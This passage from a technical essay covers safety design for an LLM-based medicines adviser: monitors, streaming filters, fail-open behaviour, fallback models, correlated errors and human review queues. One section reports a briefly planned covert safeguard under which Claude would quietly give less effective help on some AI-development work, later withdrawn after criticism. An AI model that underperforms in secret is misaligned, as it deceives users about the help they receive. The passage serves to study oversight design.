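
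At roughly four characters a token, 1,000 characters is 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing in this example. Few people read that fast, so a user may not yet have reached a dangerous sentence near the end of a long answer, but will probably have read one at the beginning. In a sample that Microsoft publishes, a user asks for song lyrics, and the service sends the words one by one before it reports protected text in a passage of almost 1,000 characters. The application itself has to remove that passage from the screen.

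Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default method for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools, if the application can remove text it has already displayed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for software developers, passes on advice from users who switched to the asynchronous filter because the default was slow and delivered text in big chunks. A developer who follows this advice to fix slow streaming in a medicines service also gives up checking text before its release. Microsoft's standard filters check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so neither method would stop a wrong dose without a further monitor.

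The second method has a less obvious weakness. A chunk that is safe as part of the full answer can be dangerous alone. Suppose the leaflet requires four hours between doses, but the primary model writes, "You can take two more tablets now, provided that at least two hours have passed since your last dose." The first chunk ends after "now" and passes because nothing in it is wrong. The monitor then detects the two-hour error in the second chunk and blocks that chunk. The user is left with "You can take two more tablets now", which is worse advice than the full sentence because it gives no waiting time.

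Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, provide a framework for describing what the user has received in such cases, which they call selective generation. An alarm partway through divides an answer into three parts:

- the opening, which the user already has
- the flagged token, which the system withholds
- the rest, which the model never writes.

The paper's own monitor reads the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and can stop an answer at any point. The paper evaluates the monitor by token coverage, the average share of each answer that reaches the user, and by selective risk, the share of the delivered text that is wrong.

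In one test on questions that Llama-2-13B answered from supplied passages, the monitor cut the share of wrong text by more than 43% while keeping 90% of the tokens. It left 73% of answers complete. The other 27% must have stopped, on average, after about 63% of their length, since 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.63 is about 0.90. The framework's measure, selective risk, counts only wrong tokens in the text that is kept. "You can take two more tablets now" would score zero, because the error is in the part the system withheld. An operator who relies on this measure would miss the most dangerous consequence of stopping early.

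Robots have a similar problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load, and that a controlled move to a lower-risk position may be better. A text system can do the equivalent by stopping only where the answer so far makes sense by itself. It can release whole sentences instead of fixed numbers of tokens. Before each release, the monitor can assess all the text the user would have received as though the answer ended there, and hold back a sentence that needs the next one to be safe. Developers can also prompt the model to put conditions first, as in "If at least four hours have passed since your last dose, you can take two more tablets."

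For doses, holding the full answer is worth the extra seven seconds. If an operator does show text early, the message after an alarm should refer to what the user has read. For example, "Please ignore the advice above about taking more tablets" cancels the advice about two more tablets, which "Something went wrong" would leave in place. The prepared answer can follow.

### When the monitor does not respond in time

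A monitor can also crash or take too long, which leaves the system with a draft and no verdict. A system that fails closed blocks the draft, while one that fails open lets it through.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that its filter fails open, so if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the normal success code, 200, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in the filter results. An application that doesn't check for this entry will show unchecked text as if it had passed. An advice service can fail closed instead by checking for the entry and blocking the answer when it appears.

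In Malomgré and Simoens's design, whether the system blocks a draft depends on risk. For high-risk actions, it blocks the draft and creates a priority audit case. For lower-risk ones, it may let the draft through, but it must log the case and escalate it for review. If timeouts continue, a circuit breaker moves the whole service to a reduced mode.

The earlier rule for withholding an answer puts this policy in numbers. Without a verdict, the operator's best estimate of the error probability p is the share of unsafe drafts for that type of question. Failing closed is better when p is above L_s / L_w, the harm from giving no answer divided by the harm from giving a wrong one. If a wrong answer about storage does 10 units of harm and no answer does 1, the threshold is 10%, so with 1% of drafts unsafe the system should fail open. If a wrong insulin dose does 100 units of harm and referring the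 patient to the diabetes team does 2, the threshold is 2%, so with 10% of drafts unsafe the system should fail closed.

Drafts that time out may be worse than average, however, because long answers to complicated questions take longer to check and contain more statements that could be wrong. The cold-remedy question has a threshold of 2%, so the system would fail open at the service's average error rate of 1%, but it should fail closed if 3% of timed-out drafts are unsafe. Pharmacists can estimate the error rate for timed-out drafts by reviewing a sample of them.

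A more basic objection is that something has to judge the risk before the rule can apply. The monitor cannot do this during an outage, and a separate classifier can be wrong. For example, it might miss the risk when a parent asks about ibuprofen and mentions in the next sentence that her son has swallowed some. If 100 high-risk questions arrive during an outage and the classifier labels 10 of them low-risk, 10 patients get unchecked answers even though the policy seems to protect them.

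Malomgré and Simoens's categories don't settle the matter either. Their examples of high-risk actions are irreversible operations, use of privileged tools and high-impact physical actions. An advice system does none of these in the ordinary sense, but all its answers are hard to take back once someone has read them. A low-risk question can also get a high-risk answer, as when a user asks where to store a medicine and the model adds advice on making up for a missed dose.

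These objections favour a narrow exception over an even split between failing open and failing closed. The system fails closed unless simple code, running separately from the monitor, can establish that both the question and the draft are harmless. For instance, the code might require that the question be on a short list of storage and delivery topics, and that the draft contain no dose, time interval or mention of symptoms. This check will reject many harmless answers, but only while the monitor is not working.

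After failing open, the system should keep the draft in the queue and finish checking it when the monitor recovers. If the alarm then fires, the system can issue a correction, as with the asynchronous filter, although the delay may be minutes instead of seconds.

### The flagged draft in the conversation history

Blocking a draft keeps it from the user, but the software may still save it as the adviser's reply. If it does, the blocked text goes back to the model with each new question and affects the next answer in the same way as text the user has read.

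Suppose the monitor blocks a draft that gives a two-hour gap between doses, and the patient gets the leaflet passage instead. The software keeps the blocked draft in the model's input. When the patient then writes, "I took one at three o'clock. When can I have the next?", the model is more likely to answer "five o'clock". This error is harder to catch than the first, because a monitor that checks only the new draft finds a time of day but no interval to compare with the leaflet.

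An input filter may not catch a problem in an earlier reply. Microsoft, for example, says its checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm apply to the user's latest message in a chat. Software that summarises long conversations to save space may also include the two-hour gap in the summary without marking it as rejected, and software that stores answers to common questions for reuse could send a blocked draft to other patients.

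The remedy is to keep two records. The history sent to the model should contain what the user saw, in this case the leaflet passage. The blocked draft should go in a separate log for the pharmacists and engineers who investigate alarms. For the same reason, a retry should start from the original input, without the rejected draft.

Streaming complicates this rule, because the user may have read part of a draft before the alarm. If the software deletes that part from the history, the model lacks the context to interpret a question such as "So should I take the two tablets or not?" If the software keeps the text unchanged, the dangerous advice continues to influence later answers. The software can instead replace the text with a fixed note that gives the context and the correct interval: "The service withdrew an earlier answer about taking two more tablets. The leaflet requires a gap of at least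 four hours." Operators can test the note by replaying the same follow-up questions with the original draft, with the note and with neither, and counting how often the answers repeat the wrong interval.

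## What the system falls back to

When the monitor rejects a draft about a missed dose, the illustrative adviser shows the patient a passage from the leaflet. The operator could instead have chosen a second generative model to write another answer, ordinary code to work one out from written rules, or a fixed text. A pharmacist could also take over, if one is free. None of the automatic options matches the proven safety controller of a Simplex design, so the operator has to know how each one can fail.

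### Four automatic fallbacks

Suppose a patient writes at 8 a.m., "I forgot my 10 p.m. tablet. Should I take two now?"

A second generative model can answer the exact question and account for the patient's other medicines. But its wrong answers can be as fluent as the primary model's, so a monitor needs to check its draft too.

Retrieved text is less flexible than generated text. When a patient asks about a missed dose, the software finds the relevant paragraph in the medicine's leaflet and prints it word for word, so it cannot invent anything. But the search may return the wrong leaflet, and the patient has to apply the paragraph herself. If it tells her to take the tablet "unless it is almost time for your next dose", and it is 8 a.m. with her next dose due at 10 p.m., she has to decide whether that is close enough to skip the missed tablet.

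A rule-based answer removes that uncertainty. If the leaflet allows a tablet to be taken up to 12 hours late, code can calculate that she is 10 hours late and display the instruction to take one tablet now and the next at the usual time. Engineers can test the rule just below and just above 12 hours. But someone has to write such a rule for every medicine, and a rule for one missed dose doesn't cover a patient who has missed three.

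The system can fall back to fixed text that is the same for every user, such as "Do not take a double dose. Your pharmacist can tell you when to take the next one", with a phone number. This is the least helpful fallback for the user, but it is hard to break.

| Fallback | Quality of the answer | Independence from the primary model | Capacity | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second generative model | Fits the question, on any subject | Often low, and the operator has to measure it | Limited by the provider's quota and the cost per answer | Only by sampling, repeated after every update |
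| Retrieved source text | Accurate if the passage is the right one, but general | High, unless both use the same search | High | Staff can review every passage and test the search |
| Rule-based answer | Exact within its rules, and nothing outside them | High, if the primary model does not supply the data | High | Engineers can test every rule and limit |
| Fixed text | Safe but general | Very high, if the system picks the right text | Almost unlimited, even without a connection | Staff can read every text and ring every number |

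An operator can put these fallbacks in sequence. The system gives the code's answer if a rule applies, otherwise the leaflet passage, and the fixed text if neither is available. Each step needs fewer working parts than the one before.

The rule-based option works best if it never depended on the language model. *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated traffic-control system in which a language model only translates instructions, such as an order to let an ambulance through, into numerical priorities. A separate controller chooses the signals and can keep running if the language model fails. Similarly, a medicines adviser could use its model only to extract the drug and the time of the missed dose from the patient's message. If the model fails, a form with two fields can collect the same information for the same rule-based code.

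### A deployed example: Oralytics

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. In a clinical trial with 79 participants between September 2023 and July 2024, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each of them a prompt, and learned from how they brushed. The algorithm did not generate text, but *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists every time a fallback ran, information that operators rarely publish.

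The design relied on preparing decisions early. Every morning, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the server chose prompts for that day and the following 69, and the app kept the latest schedule it had received. The team had specified three fallbacks before the trial began:

- If the phone could not get a new schedule, it used the stored one.
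- If the server could not build a schedule properly, it chose each prompt at random, with a probability of 0.5.
- If data for the learning step were missing or malformed, the server stored them but did not learn from them.

All three fallbacks ran during the trial. The stored schedule covered two server outages of two days each, which affected 23 and 24 participants. The random schedule ran three times, for seven participants in all. The server left data out of the learning step on eight days, for one participant each day. If each participant counts once per affected day, the stored schedule handled 94 of 109 cases, or 86%.

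The stored schedule was useful because it was on the phone, so a server failure could not affect it. An advice service can likewise keep the emergency instruction and the leaflets for a patient's own medicines on the patient's phone. Unlike a prompt schedule from last week, a leaflet from last year might do harm, so the app should check a leaflet's date before showing it.

Falling back to a random choice is less suitable for advice systems. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* because participants still received a decision and the researchers still got complete data. But a badly timed reminder to brush does almost no harm, whereas nobody would pick a dose at random.

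The fallbacks did not cover a separate engineering fault, which made the data from seven participants unusable. The trial also did not compare participants with and without fallbacks, so it shows that the mechanisms ran as planned but not whether they improved participants' dental health.

### When the fallback fails too

MiWaves, a related app that aims to reduce cannabis use, crashed during its pilot study. Ghosh and colleagues report that its algorithm and the software that delivered its decisions shared one machine, and memory problems eventually crashed both. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two components, so neither could have served as a backup for the other.

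Two language models can fail together without sharing a machine. Suppose the primary model errs on 4% of questions and the fallback on 6%. If their errors are independent, both err on

0.04 × 0.06 = 0.24% of questions.

But if the fallback errs on half of the questions that the primary model gets wrong, both err on

0.04 × 0.5 = 2%.

That is more than eight times as many, although neither model has become less accurate. The fallback would still have an error rate of 6% in a test on ordinary questions. The operator needs to know its error rate on the questions that cause alarms, because those are the questions it will answer.

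The illustrative adviser's primary model errs on 1% of questions, and at the sensitive setting its monitor flags 585 drafts a day, 90 of them unsafe. A second model that errs on 6% of all questions, but on half of the questions the primary model gets wrong, would get about 45 of those 90 wrong and about 28 of the other 495. If the system released the second model's answers unchecked, patients would receive about 73 wrong answers a day. With the penalties from the cold-remedy question, the harm would be about 7,300 units, compared with 1,170 from giving all 585 patients no answer. Running the same monitor on the second model's drafts would cut the harm to about 900, slightly better than giving no answer, provided that the monitor still detects 90% of the errors.

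### Evidence on shared errors

The classic experiment on shared errors used human programmers to test an assumption behind N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write the same program, and the versions run together and take a majority vote, on the assumption that the teams will make different mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without contact with each other, then ran each program on a million random inputs. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs. At the 99% confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, in a conclusion that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog. They cautioned that this result applied to the particular problem they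 had set. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and the two later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accuse some critics of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 programs that passed the original entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

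Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs and the average trio on 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Five versions under majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, that share fell below 30%. An advice system would gain less easily from a vote, because software can't compare two paragraphs about a dose as exactly as it can compare two programs' outputs.

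The largest study of questions with fixed answers is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An operator who picks the two best models may therefore get a pair that is especially likely to share errors.

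The 60% figure is how often the two models agree when both are wrong, not the probability that both are wrong. It matters most for a monitor that compares two models' answers. In the 4% and 6% example, where both err on 2% of questions, 60% agreement would mean that they give the same wrong answer to 1.2% of all questions. At 10,000 questions a day, the monitor would miss 120 wrong answers daily.

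*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured how often errors coincide. Across 500 calculation problems, the correlation between any two of five models in which problems they got right was between about 0.38 and 0.65. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation r, both err with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the primary model gets 4% of questions wrong and the fallback gets 6% wrong, a correlation of 0.38 between their errors means both are wrong on 2% of questions. The fallback therefore also gets wrong half of the questions the primary model gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.65, both are wrong on 3.3% of questions, and the share rises to over 80%. Correlations may differ for medicines questions or for models with lower error rates, but on this evidence it is not pessimistic to assume a share of half.

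Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting did not always select that model's answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no fallback chosen from those models could have solved them. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%, so testing models two at a time can make a large group look safer than it is. With only 17 such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

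Buying the second model from another company is therefore a weak safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring how much the two models' errors overlap, and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. To measure this overlap in models whose answers vary, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers from each model to every question and checks all 25 pairings, so that one lucky or unlucky answer does not decide the result.

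The adviser's operator can use flagged drafts to estimate directly how often a candidate fallback fails on the same questions as the main model. Pharmacists who review these drafts find about 90 unsafe ones a day. If engineers put the questions that led to those 90 drafts to the candidate and it gets 45 wrong, the two models share far too many errors, whatever the candidate's average score. This test leaves out unsafe drafts that the monitor missed, and the overlap may be different for those.

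Fallbacks that don't use a generative model, such as showing a passage from a leaflet, avoid many of these shared errors because they don't depend on what a model learned in training. They can still fail for some of the same reasons as the primary model. If the search returns last year's leaflet, the primary model may write an outdated answer, a second model may repeat it, and the retrieved passage will contain the same outdated advice. If the software has cut the patient's mention of kidney disease from the conversation, every fallback that reads the conversation will lack it. To find these shared causes, engineers can list everything each fallback needs, such as the search index, the login service and the cloud provider, and check which of these the primary model also needs.

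### Switching between models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of automatic switching. The switching it describes is meant to prevent misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and does not protect against wrong advice. But switching to guard against wrong advice involves much the same engineering problems.

Safety classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that a file or web search result can therefore cause the system to switch models, even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The fallback model depends on the subject. Higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8, and requests in areas such as virology and toxicology go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning have no fallback.

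These fallback models are deliberately less capable, because a weaker model gives an attacker less help. An advice service, however, needs a capable fallback. If the primary model fails on a patient's question, the service should not pass the question to a model that is worse at medicine, unless the operator has tested that model on such questions.

In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model.

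Companies that build their own services on Claude have to set up switching to a fallback model themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that they can accept the recommended model or name up to three to try in order. The company's software receives the name of the model that answered, but users see it only if the service displays it.

A classifier can also trigger the fallback partway through an answer. If the text is streaming to the screen, the fallback model continues from where the first model stopped, with the partial text as context, and a marker in the data shows where the models switch. If the text is not streaming, the service drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts afresh. Starting afresh is much safer for medicines advice, because a model that has to continue from a mistaken "You can take two more tablets now" begins with the error already in its answer.

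Once a conversation has switched, later requests go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This "sticky" routing avoids repeated attempts that the classifier would probably decline again. Anthropic does not guarantee it, so a company's software must be able to handle an earlier return to the original model. In an advice service, sticky routing would also affect harmless questions. If a patient triggered the classifier by asking about an overdose and then asked where to store her tablets, the fallback model would answer both questions.

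If the fallback model is too busy, the service returns the original refusal without trying it, sometimes with the name of a model that the company could contact directly. Anthropic advises companies to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect, since otherwise fallbacks turn into refusals under load. If the illustrative adviser had a quota of 60 answers an hour on a second model, it could handle its usual 49 alarms an hour. If alarms doubled to 98, 38 patients an hour would get no answer from the second model.

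The system switches models only when a classifier flags a request. If the first model is over its rate limit, overloaded or out of service, the company receives the error unchanged. The switch is a safeguard against misuse, and a server error doesn't indicate that a request is dangerous, so there is no safety reason to send it to a weaker model. An operator who wants a second model during outages has to build that separately, with enough capacity for all its traffic, not just flagged questions.

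A broader classifier sends users to the fallback more often. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The company expected many false alarms but judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. It later rewrote the rules that define forbidden and permitted content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, reports that these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefit most. The 85% figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

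OpenAI's routing is closer to what an advice service needs, because it is meant to produce a better answer. In September 2025 the company announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a slower model that reasons before answering, whichever model the user had selected. A month later it retrained a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond to distress and began routing such messages there. OpenAI said at the time that the system switched models for single messages, not whole conversations, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Most people in distress will not think to ask, so this discloses much less than a label on every answer would.

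### Telling users about a weaker answer

For about a day, Anthropic also used a fallback that it intended users not to notice. It disclosed in the 319-page document accompanying Fable 5 that the model would, without telling the user, give less effective help with some work on developing advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. One called it "secret sabotage", and critics argued that a tool should either do what a person asks or make clear that it won't. Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard so that flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8.

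*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's practical reason for originally hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so it causes fewer false alarms and can be released earlier. Anthropic has since accepted that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why, but it warned that the visible version might cause more false alarms at first. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this restriction altogether.

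The argument for hiding a fallback from users applies only when a user is trying to get around the safeguard. A patient asking about a missed dose is not doing that, and she should know that the answer is weaker than usual so that she can decide whether to ring a pharmacist. Hiding the fallback can also do more harm than giving no answer, because someone who gets a vague answer that looks complete has no reason to look elsewhere.

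A useful notice tells the patient what the fallback answer leaves out, for example, "This is the leaflet's general advice. It doesn't take account of the kidney disease you mentioned." She can then see why she might need more help. Staff can write a notice like this in advance for each type of fallback. It should not describe a fault in the software, because the patient can do nothing about that, and a phrase like "Answered by a backup model" means little to most people.

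### Keeping a fallback in working order

Some engineers avoid fallbacks almost entirely. In *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems*, Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, argues that code that runs only in an emergency is hard to test because the emergency is hard to reproduce, so its faults can go unnoticed for months or years. The code then runs for the first time when the system is already failing, and may make the failure worse.

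Gabrielson's main example is an early Amazon feature that showed delivery times. Each web server had a cache, a local store of recent results, and fell back to querying the main database directly if its cache failed. When the caches all failed together, the database could not handle the queries from every server, and a fault in a minor feature took down the whole website and halted work in the warehouses. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times. He recommends putting the effort into making the normal path more reliable.

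The argument applies to some of an advice service's fallbacks more than others. The illustrative adviser's fallbacks run about 49 times an hour, so someone would soon notice a broken leaflet search. But if the primary model goes down, all 833 questions an hour need a fallback. That is 17 times the usual number, and Amazon's database failed in this situation. Fallbacks for rare questions are also at risk. If only two parents a week ask about a child who has swallowed tablets, a wrong phone number in the emergency instruction could remain there for days before anyone uses it.

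Gabrielson's reply to his own objection is to use the fallback regularly, alongside the primary path, so that both get the same testing. The adviser could give the leaflet passage to 1% of the patients who ask routine questions, or up to 100 a day, even when no alarm has fired. Some of them would get a less convenient answer than the primary model's, so the operator should do this only where the passage serves almost as well, as it does for questions about storage.

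The operator can test a second generative model without affecting patients by having it answer a sample of live questions in the background. Patients see only the usual answers, and pharmacists compare the two sets. This tests the quality of the second model's answers but not the switch to it, which depends on ordinary code. Anthropic warns that a routine that resends failed requests may omit the fallback setting, leaving the requests most likely to need the fallback without it. Engineers can find this fault by forcing an alarm on every route a question can take through the software, including retries and background tasks.

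The usual monitoring can also miss failures of the switch. A refusal from Claude returns the normal success code, so a dashboard that counts errors does not register it. Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the counts diverge. If the adviser records 49 alarms in an hour but only 30 fallback answers, pharmacist referrals and deliberate notices of no answer combined, 19 patients probably saw an empty screen.

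The emergency instruction needs drills, because no operator would show it to patients who don't need it. Every morning, staff can send an invented poisoning question through the live service, check that the instruction appears within a second or two, and ring the number on it. Once a month, they can repeat the test from a phone with no connection and, at a quiet hour, block access to the primary model while a program sends invented questions at the full rate of 833 an hour.

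## Handing the case to a person

Some flagged questions have no suitable prepared answer. Suppose a patient writes to the illustrative adviser, "I've missed three of my evening tablets and I have kidney disease. Do I just start again?" The rule-based code covers one missed dose, the leaflet doesn't mention three, and the fixed text only tells her not to take a double dose. The system therefore escalates the case, that is, passes it to a person with the authority to decide it.

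### The escalation step by step

1. The patient gets an immediate reply with safe interim advice and an expected waiting time.
2. The software sends the case to the person responsible for that type of question.
3. That person reads the question and the evidence, and decides what the patient should be told.
4. The patient gets the answer, with a label saying that a pharmacist wrote or checked it.
5. The software records the decision, so that engineers can later count false alarms and missed errors.

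The operator has to decide in advance who receives which questions. This one goes to the pharmacist on duty, while a question about insulin might go to the patient's diabetes team. Before any AI system gets more freedom to act, *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) requires each safety property to have a measurable signal, an action specified beforehand and a clearly assigned owner for escalations. An alarm that arrives in a shared inbox has no owner, and everyone who sees it may assume that a colleague has replied.

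The pharmacist needs the whole question, the relevant part of the conversation and whatever the patient has already seen on her screen. The reason for the alarm should be specific enough to help the pharmacist know where to look, such as "No rule covers more than one missed dose" rather than "risk score 0.62". The pharmacist should also see the leaflet passage with its date, the patient's prescriptions and the draft, although there is a case for hiding the draft at first.

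The pharmacist can approve the draft, correct it, write a new answer, ask the patient a question or pass the case to a doctor. A reviewer who could only approve or reject would have to throw away a draft that is right except for one number. Each choice should take about the same effort. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires filling in a form, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve.

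The patient might see a message telling her what to do while she waits and when to call for help instead: "A pharmacist is looking at your question and should reply within 10 minutes. Please don't take any extra tablets before then. If you feel faint or have chest pain, call the emergency services now."

Outside the pharmacists' working hours, the system must not promise a reply that nobody will write. It can give the number of a night pharmacy or medical helpline, and offer a reply in the morning only for questions that can safely wait. Even these questions can delay the next day's patients. If six reviewers can each finish 10 cases an hour and 48.75 new cases arrive every hour, the reviewers can clear only 11.25 old cases an hour, so a backlog of 45 would last four hours.

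### How many reviewers the service needs

At the sensitive setting, the adviser's monitor raises 585 alarms a day, or 48.75 an hour over 12 hours. If every alarm goes to a pharmacist and takes six minutes to review, each hour brings 4.875 hours of work, so five pharmacists seem to be enough.

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long callers would wait for a free telephone line, and the Erlang C formula applies his method to any queue with several servers. Let λ be the number of cases arriving per hour, μ the number one reviewer can finish per hour, c the number of reviewers, and a = λ/μ the workload. Then

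A = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

probability of having to wait = A / (A + B)

mean wait = probability of having to wait / (cμ − λ).

With five reviewers, A is about 918 and B is about 60.6, so 94% of cases wait. The reviewers can finish 50 cases an hour and 48.75 arrive, which leaves a margin of 1.25 cases an hour. The mean wait is 0.94/1.25 = 0.75 hours.

| Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Cases that have to wait | Mean wait |
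|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 94% | 45 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 54% | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | 50 seconds |

Adding a sixth reviewer cuts the wait by more than 90% because alarms arrive in clusters. Five reviewers who are busy 97.5% of the time have almost no spare capacity to catch up after one.

If alarms rise by 5%, 51.2 arrive every hour, but five reviewers can finish only 50. The queue then grows without limit, and the formula no longer gives a mean wait. The same happens without the extra alarms if reviewers slow down slightly, to 6.3 minutes a case, because five of them then finish only 47.6 an hour.

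The formula assumes that cases arrive at random at a constant average rate, that handling times follow a particular distribution, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also gives a long-run average, so a service that starts each morning with an empty queue would have waits shorter than 45 minutes for much of the day. Waits would be longer in busy periods. If alarms stayed 20% above the average, the mean wait would be 37 minutes even with six reviewers.

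An operator can also send fewer cases to people. With one automatic retry, the adviser leaves only 99 questions a day unanswered but releases eight more unsafe answers. Two reviewers could handle those 99 with a mean wait of just over a minute.

### When the queue is full

The operator should base the queue limit on the longest acceptable wait. With six reviewers, someone finishes a case about once a minute, so a patient with nine people ahead of her waits about 10 minutes. If that is the longest acceptable wait, the system stops adding cases when 10 are waiting.

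By the same model, about 8 of the 585 patients a day would then find the queue full. With five reviewers, the limit would be eight waiting cases, and about 44 patients a day would be turned away. If alarms rose by 5%, that number would increase to about 60. The limit would keep the queue short, but more patients would get a weaker answer.

When nobody is free to read a flagged draft, the patient should get the prepared text for their type of question and the phone number of a service that is open. The system must not release the draft unread. It also shouldn't relax the alarm threshold to shorten the queue, because that releases the same drafts without anyone deciding to.

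Cases where harm could begin soon should go to the front of the queue, except poisonings, which never enter it and get the emergency instruction at once.

### Why a person is not automatically a safe fallback

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the central difficulty of handing control to a person. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. But operators keep their skills by doing routine work, so automation leaves them out of practice when they face the hardest problems. Bainbridge also noted that people's attention fails after about half an hour of watching a source on which very little happens.

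The adviser's pharmacists see only flagged drafts. If they rarely answer ordinary questions themselves, they may lose speed and judgement. The operator can counter this by giving them some unflagged questions to answer from scratch.

Pharmacists who review flagged drafts also face alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after many false ones. Because 85% of flagged drafts are safe, a pharmacist who approved every one without reading it would usually be right, and most patients would have no complaint.

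Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice without checking it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. A pharmacist makes a commission error by approving a two-hour gap between doses, and an omission error by correcting the gap but overlooking a missing warning that the monitor didn't flag.

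The cold-remedy penalties are 100 for a wrong answer and 2 for no answer, so giving all 585 patients no answer adds up to a penalty of 1,170 a day. If reviewers approve a share x of the 90 unsafe drafts and answer everyone else correctly, the daily penalty is 9,000x. Review is therefore better than giving no answers only if reviewers approve less than 13% of the unsafe drafts, before counting any penalty for waiting.

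### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments with doctors have produced rates on both sides of that figure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older, much-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The experimenters made up the suggestions, and the error rate was high, so the figures don't apply directly to daily practice.

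Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used real model output. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

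Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of them (35%). Nearly all of these reversals happened when a citation seemed to support CORA:

- If the physician judged that at least one citation supported the wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.
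- If they saw no supporting citation, they did so in 2 of 25.

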